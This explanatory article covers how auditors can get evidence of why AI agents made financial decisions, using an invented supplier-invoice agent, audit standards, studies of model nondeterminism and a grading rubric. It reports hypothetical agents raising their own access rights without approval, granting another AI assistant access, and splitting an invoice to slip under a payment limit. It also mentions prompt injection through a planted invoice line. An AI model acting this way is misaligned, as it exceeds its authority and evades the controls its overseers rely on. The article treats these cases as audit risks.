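# Auditing the decisions of AI agents: how to obtain evidence of why an agent acted

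## What an audit of a control tests, and what an agent changes

A control is a step an organisation takes to prevent or detect an error or a breach, such as matching an invoice to an order before payment or reviewing each quarter who can log in to the payroll system. Shareholders, regulators and customers depend on controls but can rarely check that they work, so auditors do this on their behalf. The auditors gather evidence, compare it with a standard set in advance and report a conclusion.

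For decades, many of these controls have been computer programs that apply fixed rules. AI agents are now taking over some of this work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, such as querying a supplier database and then releasing a payment. An agent decides case by case, so proof that a check ran does not show the decision was sound. To judge the decision, an auditor needs evidence of why the agent acted.

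### Who audits, and by whose standards

Internal auditors work for the organisation and report to its management and board. External auditors belong to independent accounting firms. The law requires US public companies to have external auditors examine their financial statements every year, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Assessors of service providers do a narrower job. A company that rents its invoice software cannot easily test the controls inside the vendor's data centre, so the vendor hires an auditor to test them and shares the report with its customers.

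Two kinds of vendor report are common in the United States. SOC 1 reports cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2 reports cover controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A customer can't conclude much about an agent just because its vendor has one of these reports. KPMG warns in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) that a standard SOC 1 report may not address all the risks of agents that vendors build into accounting systems, and advises customers to check whether the report's control objectives explicitly cover those risks.

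Four bodies supply most of the rules and vocabulary. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, which many other countries use. It has proposed revisions to three of these standards, including the one on audit evidence, and is taking comments until December 15, 2026 (IAASB, 2026). The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) publishes the framework that US companies most often use to evaluate their controls over financial reporting. Five associations of accountants, financial executives and internal auditors fund COSO. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern information systems.

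### Design and operation

An auditor tests a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people carried it out as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether it worked as designed throughout the audited period and, if a person performs it, whether that person had the necessary authority and competence.

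The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, classifies failures the same way. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would miss its objective even if it operated perfectly. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not operate as designed, or when the wrong person operates it. If a company requires a manager's approval for payments above $10,000 but does nothing to stop staff from splitting a $16,000 invoice in two, the control's design is deficient, however carefully the manager reviews each request. If the company closes that gap but the manager approves every request without reading it, the deficiency is in operation.

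Controls can also be preventive, stopping an error before it happens (such as a block on a payment), or detective, finding it afterwards (such as a monthly comparison of payments with bank statements). Most organisations use both because neither is perfect. Auditors do not expect perfection, and under AS 2201 a control can count as effective despite an occasional deviation, meaning a tested case that fails the control's standard.

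A clean set of accounts does not prove that a control works. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the control directly rather than infer that it works from the absence of errors elsewhere. For example, a clerk who never verifies changes to suppliers' bank details will have a clean record until the first forged change arrives.

### How auditors test a control

Auditors use four main procedures to test whether a control operated. They appear below in the PCAOB's order, from the one that ordinarily produces the least evidence to the one that produces the most. The descriptions come from *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence.

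| Procedure | What the auditor does | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people how they perform the control | Weakest; never sufficient alone to conclude that a control works |
| Observation | Watches someone perform the control | Covers only that moment, and people may act differently under observation |
| Inspection | Examines records, for example for evidence of an authorisation | Varies with the source of the record and the controls over it |
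| Re-performance | Carries out the control again, independently | Ordinarily the strongest |

Auditors combine methods of gathering evidence. In a walkthrough, for example, the auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the financial records, questioning staff and examining documents at each important step.

In this ranking, reading an agent's explanation of its own decision is closer to inquiry than to inspection. The explanation may look like a document because it is stored in a log, but it comes from the same system that performed the control. The PCAOB wrote its rule about inquiry with company personnel in mind, but the same reasoning applies to an agent, whose account of its own work needs corroboration from another source.

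An auditor re-performs a control by carrying it out independently, for example by matching the invoice, order and delivery receipt again. Running the same agent again on the same inputs is a useful test of whether it repeats its decision, but it is not an independent check, because the agent can make the same mistake twice.

### Manual, automated and agent-made decisions

A clerk who compares invoices with orders by hand performs a manual control. The result depends on the clerk's competence and attention, and it can be worse when the clerk is busy.

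An automated control is a program that applies a fixed rule. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes such systems from AI by their need for explicit programming for every action and decision. As long as nobody changes the program, it handles similar cases the same way, so auditors commonly test it once for each type of transaction, which is called a test of one. They can do so only because IT general controls, which cover access, program changes and operations, justify assuming that the program stayed the same.

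An agent's decision fits neither description well. KPMG gives the example of an agent that performs a three-way match, comparing an invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivery. The documents can arrive in several formats. A conventional program would have the business rules in its code, but the agent receives them as written instructions. Its model interprets those instructions again for each invoice, and the output can vary. COSO describes generative AI as probabilistic and advises organisations to treat its outputs as claims that need validation.

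Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors would generally expect an automated control to carry lower risk than one that relies on an individual, provided the IT general controls are effective. They also have to weigh the control's complexity and the significance of the judgements it involves. These considerations used to lead to similar risk ratings, because programs did simple work and left the judgements to people. An agent is automated but also makes judgements, so an auditor who rates it as low risk just because it is automated has not weighed its complexity or the significance of those judgements.

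Real processes mix all three kinds of decision. COSO describes a reconciliation agent that posts an accounting entry by itself only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception arises. Everything else goes to human review. The threshold is an automated control, the match is an agent-made decision and the review is manual. An auditor who tests only the threshold can establish whether the agent applied it correctly, but not whether the matches it posted were correct.

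### An invented example: the supplier invoice agent

In an invented example, a company's agent handles 40,000 supplier invoices a year. The agent may on its own pay an invoice of up to $10,000. Otherwise it holds the invoice or escalates it to an employee. A separate check, a fixed rule in ordinary software, blocks the agent from paying anything above its limit.

An outside vendor supplies the agent's model and updates it after the agent has handled 24,000 invoices, so a different version handles the remaining 16,000. This matters to an external auditor who plans to rely on the control for the whole year, because the PCAOB requires evidence that a control operated effectively during the entire period of reliance.

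During the year, one supplier's bank details change. Company policy requires a call-back before the next payment, in which an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file and confirms that the change is genuine. The call-back is meant to stop a thief from diverting payments by changing a supplier's bank details. Three days after the change, the agent pays that supplier's invoice for $9,400, although nobody has made the call.

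The amount-limit check correctly passed, since $9,400 is less than $10,000. An auditor could inspect the check's log or re-perform the comparison and would find no error. But the payment was still wrong, because the policy required a call before payment and the call never took place. This would be true even if the new account had turned out to belong to the supplier.

Whether this is a failure of design or of operation depends on how the company set up the process. If the company wrote the call-back rule into the agent's instructions and gave the agent access to the history of bank-detail changes and a way to request a call, an adequate control may have failed in operation. If the rule appeared only in a manual for human staff, the agent's process lacked the control, and the deficiency is one of design. A stricter reviewer might call the first arrangement badly designed too, arguing that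 a condition this important belongs in fixed software that blocks the payment. KPMG also warns that agent workflows can merge roles that companies keep separate, and here the same system judged the invoice fit to pay and released the money.

### From "who did what" to "why"

In the example, the log shows which account made the payment, to whom, for how much and when. In a 2025 ISACA article, the cybersecurity professional Nirupam Samanta argues that answering "Who did what?" is no longer enough. He writes that auditors must also be able to establish why an action occurred, particularly when an AI system made the decision.

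Samanta supports the argument with hypothetical scenarios. In one, a company tells an agent to optimise system performance, and the agent temporarily raises its own access rights to do so. Auditors later ask why a service account had elevated access for 30 minutes. They find no ticket or human approval, only a log entry recording that the permission was "temporarily elevated to complete task". In another, an agent gives a new AI assistant read access to a knowledge system. When asked why, it replies that the access was necessary to complete the user's objective.

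Both agents gave a reason, and both reasons may have been accurate, but neither is evidence that someone with authority had accepted the reason, as a ticket or a manager's sign-off would have been. Samanta proposes fuller logging, including the intent behind each decision, the inputs and the alternatives the agent rejected. That would help, but the logged intent would still be the agent's own description, and more detail would not necessarily make it more accurate.

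Audit firms see a similar shift but disagree somewhat about how far it goes. EY gives COSO's guidance on generative AI a strong reading, in which it requires real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgements as well as validation of the final outputs. Deloitte, in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, considers the guidance most effective as an extension of COSO's 2013 framework and "not as a prescriptive rulebook". COSO itself says that how much information an organisation should keep depends on the level of explainability the particular control needs.

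### Three meanings of "why"

"Why" can mean the cause that produced the action, the reason the agent gave for it, or the justification a reviewer would accept. Auditors seldom had to separate these with a fixed program, because the rule in the code produced the result, the documentation stated the same rule, and management had approved that rule before the program went live. With an agent the three can differ, as in the case of the $9,400 payment.

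The cause is whatever made the agent pay the invoice when it should have held it, and several explanations fit the facts. The agent may never have looked up the supplier's recent changes. It may have retrieved the change of bank details and paid anyway. If the payment came after the vendor's update, the new version of the model may have followed the call-back instruction less reliably than the old one. Or someone may have tried to steer the agent by planting a line in the invoice claiming that the call had already taken place, an attack called prompt injection. Each possibility requires a different fix and implies a different number of other bad payments to look for. COSO's list of root causes for failures of generative AI includes retrieval issues, prompt design, model changes outside change control and vendor changes. A log can narrow down the possibilities, for instance by showing that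 the agent never queried the supplier's record. To find out whether a fact the agent had in front of it affected the decision, the auditor has to experiment by running the agent again with only that fact changed and seeing whether the decision changes.

The stated reason is the explanation the agent gives, in its reasoning text or afterwards. Suppose the agent recorded in the log that the invoice matched the order and the delivery record and was within the payment limit. To establish that the agent gave this reason, the auditor needs only the stored text and some assurance that nobody has altered it. Every statement in the explanation is true, so a hurried reviewer could well accept it without noticing the problem, which is what it omits. The true statements also don't show that the agent paid because of the match and the limit, which is again a question of cause.

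A decision's justification is the case for it that a competent reviewer would accept, given the information the agent had or should have obtained. The $9,400 payment has no justification. An auditor can establish this from the policy, the date the bank details changed and the absence of any record of a call, without asking the agent for an explanation or looking inside the model. The auditor does need a standard, set beforehand, for what counts as acceptable.

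A good answer in one sense does not guarantee a good answer in the other two. An agent might pay an invoice that any reviewer would approve but give an explanation that had no part in the decision. Or it might accurately report a cause that no reviewer would accept, such as a supplier's email being marked urgent. Which answer matters most depends on who is asking. An external auditor who has to decide whether the control operated effectively mainly needs to know whether the sampled payments were justified. The company also needs to know the cause so that it can repair the agent and find any other payments that went wrong in the same way.

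## Why one test of an automated control does not carry over to an agent

The number of the year's payments an auditor has to examine depends on whether a fixed rule or an agent decided to make them. The auditor can test the rule that blocks payments above $10,000 with two invoices, one for $9,000, which should pass, and one for $11,000, which should be blocked. If both results are correct, the auditor can conclude that the rule worked on all 40,000 invoices. But the auditor would learn almost nothing from two invoices about how well the agent judges whether an invoice should be paid.

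### The argument behind the test of one

The test of one rests on three premises:

1. The logic is fixed. The program applies the rule its developers wrote, and only that rule.
2. Like inputs get like treatment. Any case of a given type therefore shows what the program does with every case of that type.
3. IT general controls catch changes. If someone altered the program during the year, these controls would bring it to light.

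If all three conditions hold, one test per type of transaction covers the whole period. The AUASB's *ASA315 Appendix5 2020* (2021), part of an Australian auditing standard, lists the consistent application of "predefined business rules" first among the benefits of IT.

In practice auditors also look at the rule itself. *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* (Toshkoff and Sacramone) describes this for a three-way match in SAP, a widely used business system. The tester first reads the tolerances stored in the system, which determine how far an invoice may differ from the order and the delivery record. The tester then simulates one transaction that should pass and one that should fail. The tester learns from the tolerances which features of an invoice the program uses, and so which invoices count as the same type. Without that knowledge, the tester could not generalize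 from the two simulated transactions to other invoices.

### Benchmarking: relying on last year's test

The same reasoning lets auditors carry a test from one year into the next. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking and sets out the conditions in paragraphs B28 to B33 of AS 2201. It allows benchmarking because fully automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure. Once an auditor has tested such a control to establish a baseline, the auditor may conclude in a later year that the control is still effective without repeating the earlier tests. To do so, the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline and continue to test the IT general controls, which must be effective.

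Three factors make a control better suited to benchmarking: the auditor can match it to a defined program, the application changes little from period to period, and there is a reliable report of when the company's programs were compiled. The PCAOB considers the method especially effective for purchased software when the possibility of changes is remote, for example because the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. It also warns that a control may depend on data outside the program, as a calculation of interest income depends on an accurate table of rates.

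The auditor has to decide when to establish a new baseline, considering the strength of the IT controls, any changes to the programs, the consequences of errors and whether business conditions have changed. For instance, a control built for a file of positive amounts stops being effective once credits appear in the file. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval. Toshkoff and Sacramone say the usual practice is three years, and they would not benchmark some controls in high-risk areas such as revenue.

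Kognitos' *What Your SOX Auditor Will Ask About Your AI Automation* says that an amended AS 2201 has recently expanded this provision. (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law behind these audits.) The claim appears to be wrong. The PCAOB amended AS 2201 as part of a package on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, and it lists only changes to paragraph .09, on planning the audit, and a new paragraph .99, both effective on December 15, 2026. Kognitos sells automation that it describes as deterministic, so it benefits if customers believe the rules now favour such products.

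Kognitos has a stronger case when it argues that decisions made by a language model are hard to benchmark. The $10,000 rule meets every condition for benchmarking, but the agent's judgement does not. The auditor can match the agent's written instructions to a file, but how the model interprets them depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, which nobody can read as a set of rules. The nearest thing to a compilation date is a version label, which helps only if the vendor issues a new one for every change. Buying the software is also much less reassuring, because the vendor can alter a hosted model even if the customer cannot.

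### Where the variation comes from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation in agents by the layer at which they enter. Comparing the main sources with the premises of the test of one shows that the test fails for several separate reasons, so fixing one of them does not make the test valid.

| Source of variation | What can differ | Premise it undermines |
|---|---|---|
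| Random sampling of words | The words the model produces, including the name of the next action | Like inputs get like treatment |
| Batching and rounding | The model's scores, even with random sampling switched off | Like inputs get like treatment |
| Vendor updates | The model itself | IT general controls catch changes |
| Retrieved context | The records the model has in front of it | Like inputs get like treatment |
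| Memory | What the agent has stored from earlier cases | IT general controls catch changes |
| Pursuit of a goal | The steps the agent takes, especially after a setback | The logic is fixed |

Random sampling is the best known. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If z_i is the score of option i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of that option is

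p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible actions. They assign scores of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking the customer for clarification and −1.0 to denying the request. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, in that order. The same message from the same customer would therefore lead to a look-up in about two runs out of three, and occasionally to a denial. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a look-up is 87% and that of a denial is 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, a look-up has a probability of 45% and a denial 8%.

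A different random draw often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which action an agent takes, and therefore what information the agent gets back and what it decides next. This variation is reproducible in principle, because the "random" numbers come from a program whose output depends on its starting state. Running the same model with the same starting state, full input and computing environment produces the same text again.

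### An experiment at temperature zero

A company can also set the temperature to zero, which usually makes the software pick the highest-scoring token every time, but the outputs can still differ. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

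Computers store the numbers in a language model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The token scores for one user's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can be enough to change which one scores higher, and everything after it may then differ too.

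The researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the improved version was slower, taking 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result with SGLang, a program for running language models. Its developers ran prompts in varying batches, with 50 trials per test. The normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs in a test, and the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34%, and the developers recommended it primarily for debugging and reproducibility. A company that runs its own model could turn this mode on before an audit, but one that rents a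 model through a vendor's service usually cannot.

These experiments count any difference in wording, which exaggerates the problem for an auditor. For example, both answers about Feynman's birthplace were right, because Queens is in New York City. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) measured how often agents repeated their decisions and the steps that led to them, which is closer to what an auditor needs. In July 2026 he ran two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, at their default sampling settings, three times each on 100 synthetic cases. Half the cases were compliance alerts and half were errors in financial data. On average, 95% of the first model's runs on a case gave the most common decision, and 94% of the second's did. For the full path, meaning the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and results, the averages were only 52% and 45%. Some of the differences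 in path were trivial, such as a reworded reason for escalating.

On these figures, agents are fairly consistent in what they decide but much less consistent in how they reach the decision. Khatchadourian tested two smaller models on a fixed four-tool workflow, and in every case that had complete records, they repeated the same decision and path all eight times. This suggests that giving an agent less freedom to choose its steps makes it more repeatable, although the models and cases also differed.

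### Why identical outputs would still not be enough

Even if the company's model always made the same decision about the same invoice, an auditor who ran one invoice 1,000 times would learn only what the agent does with that invoice. To apply the result of a test of one to other invoices of the same type, the auditor has to know which features of an invoice affect the decision. For the $10,000 rule only the amount matters, so a $9,000 invoice can stand in for one of $9,400. For the agent, nobody has a complete list of the features that matter. They might include the invoice's layout, its language, or how far down the supplier's history the change of bank details appears.

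Some evidence suggests that such details matter. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two older, smaller models at temperature zero. On exact repeats, gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Outputs varied markedly more when the researchers altered the inputs. These results measure differences in wording rather than in decisions, but they cast doubt on the idea that an auditor can treat similar inputs to a model as interchangeable.

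An agent that gives consistent answers can still be wrong. In Khatchadourian's tests on synthetic banking tasks, models judging whether an action was authorised sometimes gave the same answer repeatedly, even though it conflicted with the rule he had written for the case.

### Updates, retrieved records, memory and goals

The remaining sources of variation come from the world around the model, so deterministic arithmetic does not remove them. In the invoice example, the vendor updates the model after 24,000 invoices. The company's change log may contain no entry for the update, because none of its staff changed anything. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier called a system fingerprint to help them track such changes. An auditor can ask whether the company stored it.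 Kognitos recommends pinning, which means fixing the model version and testing any upgrade before it goes live. Pinning largely restores ordinary change control, provided the vendor offers it and keeps the pinned version available.

Retrieved context is the agent's equivalent of the PCAOB's table of interest rates, but it is harder to control. A rate table is one file with an owner, whereas an agent may draw on supplier histories, emails and policy documents, and often writes its own search terms. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs but worded one search differently. That run found no history of similar problems, while the other two found an entry recording 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. All three runs still escalated the case. An invoice agent's search could miss the entry recording the change of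 bank details in the same way.

The effect seems to vary by task. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, models still wrote database queries consistently at a low temperature of 0.2, but their consistency fell to between 25% and 75% on tasks that relied on retrieved documents.

An agent's behavior can also change gradually through memory, because some agents store notes from past cases and read them later. If the invoice agent noted in March that one supplier's changes to its bank details were always genuine, it might check that supplier's next change less strictly. The program, instructions and model would be the same as in February, so no IT general control over program changes would detect the difference.

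Agents also pursue goals. When a control refuses a request, a conventional program typically stops or follows a prewritten error routine, but an agent's model uses the refusal to work out its next step. If the amount-limit rule blocks a payment of $16,000, the invoice agent could escalate, as it should, or it could split the invoice and try two payments of $8,000, which the rule would allow.

In Khatchadourian's banking experiments, blocking an agent's proposed action could change the later dialogue and the agent's attempts to recover, so he compared each system as a whole. An auditor should likewise follow a blocked transaction to its end. A single test can still be enough for the amount-limit rule itself.

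### Lomidze's three failed assumptions

Some auditors conclude that existing methods need a more fundamental revision. *Need for Extension of ISACA Frameworks for Non-Deterministic and Quantum Technologies* (Lomidze, 2026) describes a hypothetical control that routes customer complaints. Complaints that allege a regulatory violation must go to the compliance department within 24 hours. If fixed rules do the routing, the auditor inspects the rules, re-performs a sample of decisions and signs off. If a language model does it, the auditor may submit the same complaint five times and see it escalated only three times.

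Lomidze, president of ISACA's chapter in Tbilisi, says the differing answer is not necessarily wrong. If the complaint plainly alleges a violation, policy requires escalation and two of the five answers are wrong. If the complaint is ambiguous, a competent reviewer might accept either answer. The auditor can tell from the disagreement between runs that the agent's decision on this complaint is unstable, but not which answer was right.

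He identifies three assumptions in audit frameworks that such a control breaks. One is that configuration determines behaviour. A company can document and approve every setting it manages, and the control's decisions can still drift when the vendor updates the model. The evidence on vendor updates, retrieved context and memory supports him on this point.

Another assumption is that a control either operated or failed over a given period. Lomidze argues that the frameworks have no way to describe a control that works in most cases but not all. This overstates the problem in audit practice, since the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. He is more persuasive about risk management, where the usual scenarios treat a control's failure as a single event. A control that fails in a small share of cases throughout the year is hard to fit into them.

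The third is that anomalies have causes an auditor can discover. A language model's outputs normally vary, so one odd result may mean nothing, or it may be the first sign that the system is getting worse. To tell the difference, the company needs a record of how much variation is normal, and Lomidze says that no current framework requires one. He considers all this "serious but tractable". He thinks an honest audit of this kind would report the observed rate of correct operation and its uncertainty.

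### Does attribute sampling fit?

Auditors already use attribute sampling to estimate rates. They draw a sample of cases, mark each as a pass or a deviation, and use the result to judge whether the deviation rate in the whole population is tolerable. Linford & Co, an audit firm, gives the example of checking whether 389 employees attended security training. The auditor starts with a sample of 25 and expands it to 40 if one of those employees did not attend.

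Lomidze says the method does not suit agents, although it looks close, for two reasons. It assumes that every deviation has a cause the company can find and fix, whereas a language model deviates by design. It also assumes that the underlying behaviour is stable over the period.

One objection is that auditors have always sampled human judgement, which is neither perfectly consistent nor perfectly stable. The PCAOB describes internal control as subject to lapses in judgement and breakdowns resulting from human failures. In *Auditing Standard No. 12*, since renumbered, it told auditors who rely on manual controls to test how consistently people apply them. If a clerk approves an invoice without reading it, auditors count the deviation, even though the lapse may have no better explanation than a model's chance draw of an unlikely token.

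The reply is largely right, because the arithmetic of sampling does not depend on what caused the deviations. By the end of the year, the invoice agent has made 40,000 decisions, and the share that did not meet the standard (the deviation rate) is fixed, however random the process that produced them. A random sample from the full year estimates this rate even if the agent's behaviour changed partway through. Stability matters when the auditor samples only part of the year and extends the result to the rest, or uses this year's rate to predict next year's.

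Lomidze also overstates the extent to which deviations lack causes. When a decision flips between runs, chance may determine the outcome in any one run, but an ambiguous instruction may have made the decision close, and the company can rewrite that instruction. Other deviations have ordinary causes, such as a failed search or a planted instruction. The auditor should look for these causes before attributing a deviation to randomness.

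Even so, an agent differs from a department of clerks in ways that affect how an auditor should sample. A company can give an agent more work without hiring anyone, so the number of bad decisions can grow quickly while the deviation rate stays the same. At a rate of 1%, 40,000 invoices produce 400 bad decisions, whether people or software made them. There may also be no employee reading each invoice who would notice something odd.

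More seriously, an agent's errors are likely to be correlated. If twenty clerks handle invoices, some may forget the call-back rule, but others will probably remember it. A single agent that misses the rule may miss it every time. Suppose 40 of the year's invoices follow a change of bank details and the agent pays all of them without a call. This fault produces a deviation rate of only 0.1%, so a random sample of 25 invoices has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 40. The auditor therefore needs to sample risky types of invoice separately. Correlation also helps, because once somebody finds the fault, the company can search its records for every other invoice with the same feature.

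The last difference is that an agent can change abruptly. Staff usually leave a department one at a time, and the PCAOB already asks auditors to consider changes in key personnel. A new model version is more like replacing the whole department overnight. Suppose the agent deviated on 1% of the first 24,000 invoices and 9% of the 16,000 after the update. Its rate for the year would be 4.2%, so it would pass if the auditor had set a tolerable rate of 5%, even though the current version's rate is almost twice the tolerable rate.

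AS 2201's rule for controls that management replaces during the year suggests how to handle this case. For an opinion on internal control at year-end, the auditor may test only the new control, provided it has been in effect long enough to assess. If the auditor also relied on the old control in auditing the year's financial statements, the auditor needs to test the old one too. For the invoice agent, the auditor would draw a separate sample for each version of the model and report a separate rate for each.

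## Setting the standard for a defensible decision and grading against it

After sampling invoices for each version of the model, the auditor has to decide which of the agent's decisions were deviations. A workable standard is that a decision is defensible if it was within the agent's authority and a competent reviewer would accept it as reasonable, given the information the agent had or should have obtained. The auditor has to settle what that authority was, what information the agent should have obtained and who counts as a competent reviewer, and should do so before looking at any results.

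### Which decisions to audit

The invoice agent decides which records to look up, whether an invoice matches its order, whether a discrepancy matters, and then whether to pay, hold or escalate the invoice. COSO recommends an inventory of every use of generative AI, with an owner, an objective, data sources and a criticality rating for each.

An auditor needs more specific entries than most inventories contain. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech, calls "AI in payables" too broad a description and recommends naming the type of work, the accounts it affects and the authorisation it needs. The consultancy would bring an agent within the scope of financial reporting controls if, for example, the agent initiates or records a transaction, changes reference data or produces information that another control relies on.

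The next step is to rank the decisions. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026), in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, propose three dimensions: how easily the organisation can reverse a wrong decision, how far the damage spreads, and how quickly it becomes costly. They note that some actions are reversible in principle but not in practice. A company can ask its bank to recall a transfer, for instance, but a thief may already have moved the money. For the invoice agent, the ranking might look like this:

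| Decision | Consequence if wrong | Can the company reverse it? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after a change of bank details | The money may go to a thief | Often not | Highest |
| Pay despite a discrepancy | The company pays for goods it did not receive | Usually, through a credit from the supplier | High |
| Pay an invoice that matches fully | Small loss per invoice, but thousands of invoices | Usually | Medium |
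| Hold an invoice | Late payment and an annoyed supplier | Mostly | Lower |
| Escalate an invoice | Wasted staff time | Yes | Lowest |

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that decisions about priorities can look low-risk because they change nothing directly. If the invoice agent classes an invoice as routine and so skips the supplier's history, no money moves at that point, but the agent will miss a change of bank details. The auditor should list such intermediate decisions too.

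### Relying on the agent or merely using it

The evidence an auditor should expect also depends on how the company uses the agent's output. Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

COSO illustrates the distinction with journal entries, the individual postings in a company's accounts. In its example of reliance, AI matches the entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In its example without reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review. When a company relies on the AI, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose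 samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. A company that doesn't rely on the AI may need to document and keep less.

On this definition, the company relies on its agent for every invoice the agent pays alone. It also relies on the agent for an escalated invoice if the employee just reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve", but not if the employee opens the order and delivery record and redoes the match. Uniqus Consultech argues that if the approval is only a quick check, the agent has effectively made the judgement. Human approval alone therefore does not take a decision out of the audit's scope.

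COSO's allowance for repeating only a sample is questionable. If an employee repeats 50 of 5,000 matches, the company still relies on the AI for the 4,950 that nobody checked. The sample tests the AI by giving evidence of how often it errs, but it doesn't remove that reliance. An auditor would do better to treat the company as relying on the AI for every unchecked match.

### Writing the standard before seeing the results

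An auditor who sees the agent's decision before setting the standard can often find a reason to accept it. Suppose the agent paid an invoice priced 3% above the order. With the payment already made, 3% may seem close enough. If the auditor had first written down the company's 2% tolerance, the decision would fail.

The auditor starts the standard with the rules that already apply: the payment policy, the limits on the agent's authority, the supplier contracts and the agent's instructions. These may conflict. If the policy requires a call-back and the instructions omit it, the auditor should grade the payment against the policy and report the omission as a design deficiency. Otherwise a company could improve its agent's grades by leaving rules out of its instructions.

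The auditor then turns the rules into questions and tests them on decisions outside the sample. If two reviewers answer a question differently, its wording may need work. Once the wording is settled, the auditor dates the standard and stops changing it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for validating a model that would label agents' statements as lies or not. The researchers used one set of 30 cases during development and a second set of 30 that people labelled only after the grading prompt was final.

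Some sampled cases will still raise questions nobody foresaw, such as a credit note for goods the company never ordered. The auditor can add a rule for such cases, but should record when and why, and apply the rule to cases already graded.

### Rules a program can check and judgements that need a reviewer

A program can check the rule "Call back after a change of bank details". For each payment, the program finds the supplier's latest change of bank details. If this was the first payment since the change, it looks for a record of a call made after the change and before the payment. If there is none, the payment is a deviation. The program can check all 40,000 invoices, so it would find every missed call-back, even if there were so few that a random sample of 25 would probably include none.

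A reviewer needs to judge whether a discrepancy has been explained. Suppose an invoice bills for 100 cartons but the delivery record shows 96, and a warehouse email says the other four are on a later truck. Whether the email justifies paying in full depends on the contract, how reliable such emails have been, and what the company normally does.

Uniqus Consultech divides the work the same way, using fixed rules and reconciliations for whatever can be calculated and independent review for judgement. Many judgements also contain a part that a program can check. A reviewer has to decide whether the discrepancy was explained, but a program can establish whether the agent opened the delivery record. The auditor should not replace the reviewer's judgement with an easier check, though. A program can confirm that the agent recorded an explanation, but the agent could pass that check by writing anything.

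### A rubric for the invoice agent

A rubric is a list of criteria with descriptions of what passes and what fails. The one below has five criteria.

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Pays a $7,200 invoice, which is within its limit | Splits a $16,000 invoice into two payments of $8,000 |
| Facts obtained | Checks the order, the delivery record and the supplier's recent changes before paying | Pays without opening the supplier's history |
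| Policy applied | Finds a change of bank details and holds the invoice until an employee has called the supplier | Finds the change and pays before anyone has called |
| Contrary evidence addressed | Sees that 96 of 100 cartons arrived and holds the invoice until the warehouse explains the difference | Notes that the invoice matches the order and ignores the delivery record |
| Escalation when unsure | Finds two orders that could match the invoice and sends both to an employee | Picks one of the two orders without any reason to prefer it, and pays |

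A decision that fails any criterion counts as a deviation. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because thorough research would then make up for an unauthorized payment. Reviewers also need one mark for criteria that do not apply and another for cases where the record does not contain enough evidence to judge.

The $9,400 payment without a call-back fails on policy. It also fails on facts if the agent never looked up the supplier's recent changes. It is a deviation either way, but the company needs to know which criteria failed to repair the agent. COSO expects organisations to move towards separate tolerances for several aspects of an AI system's performance instead of a single pass or fail. The auditor can count each deviation once in the overall rate and also report failures by criterion.

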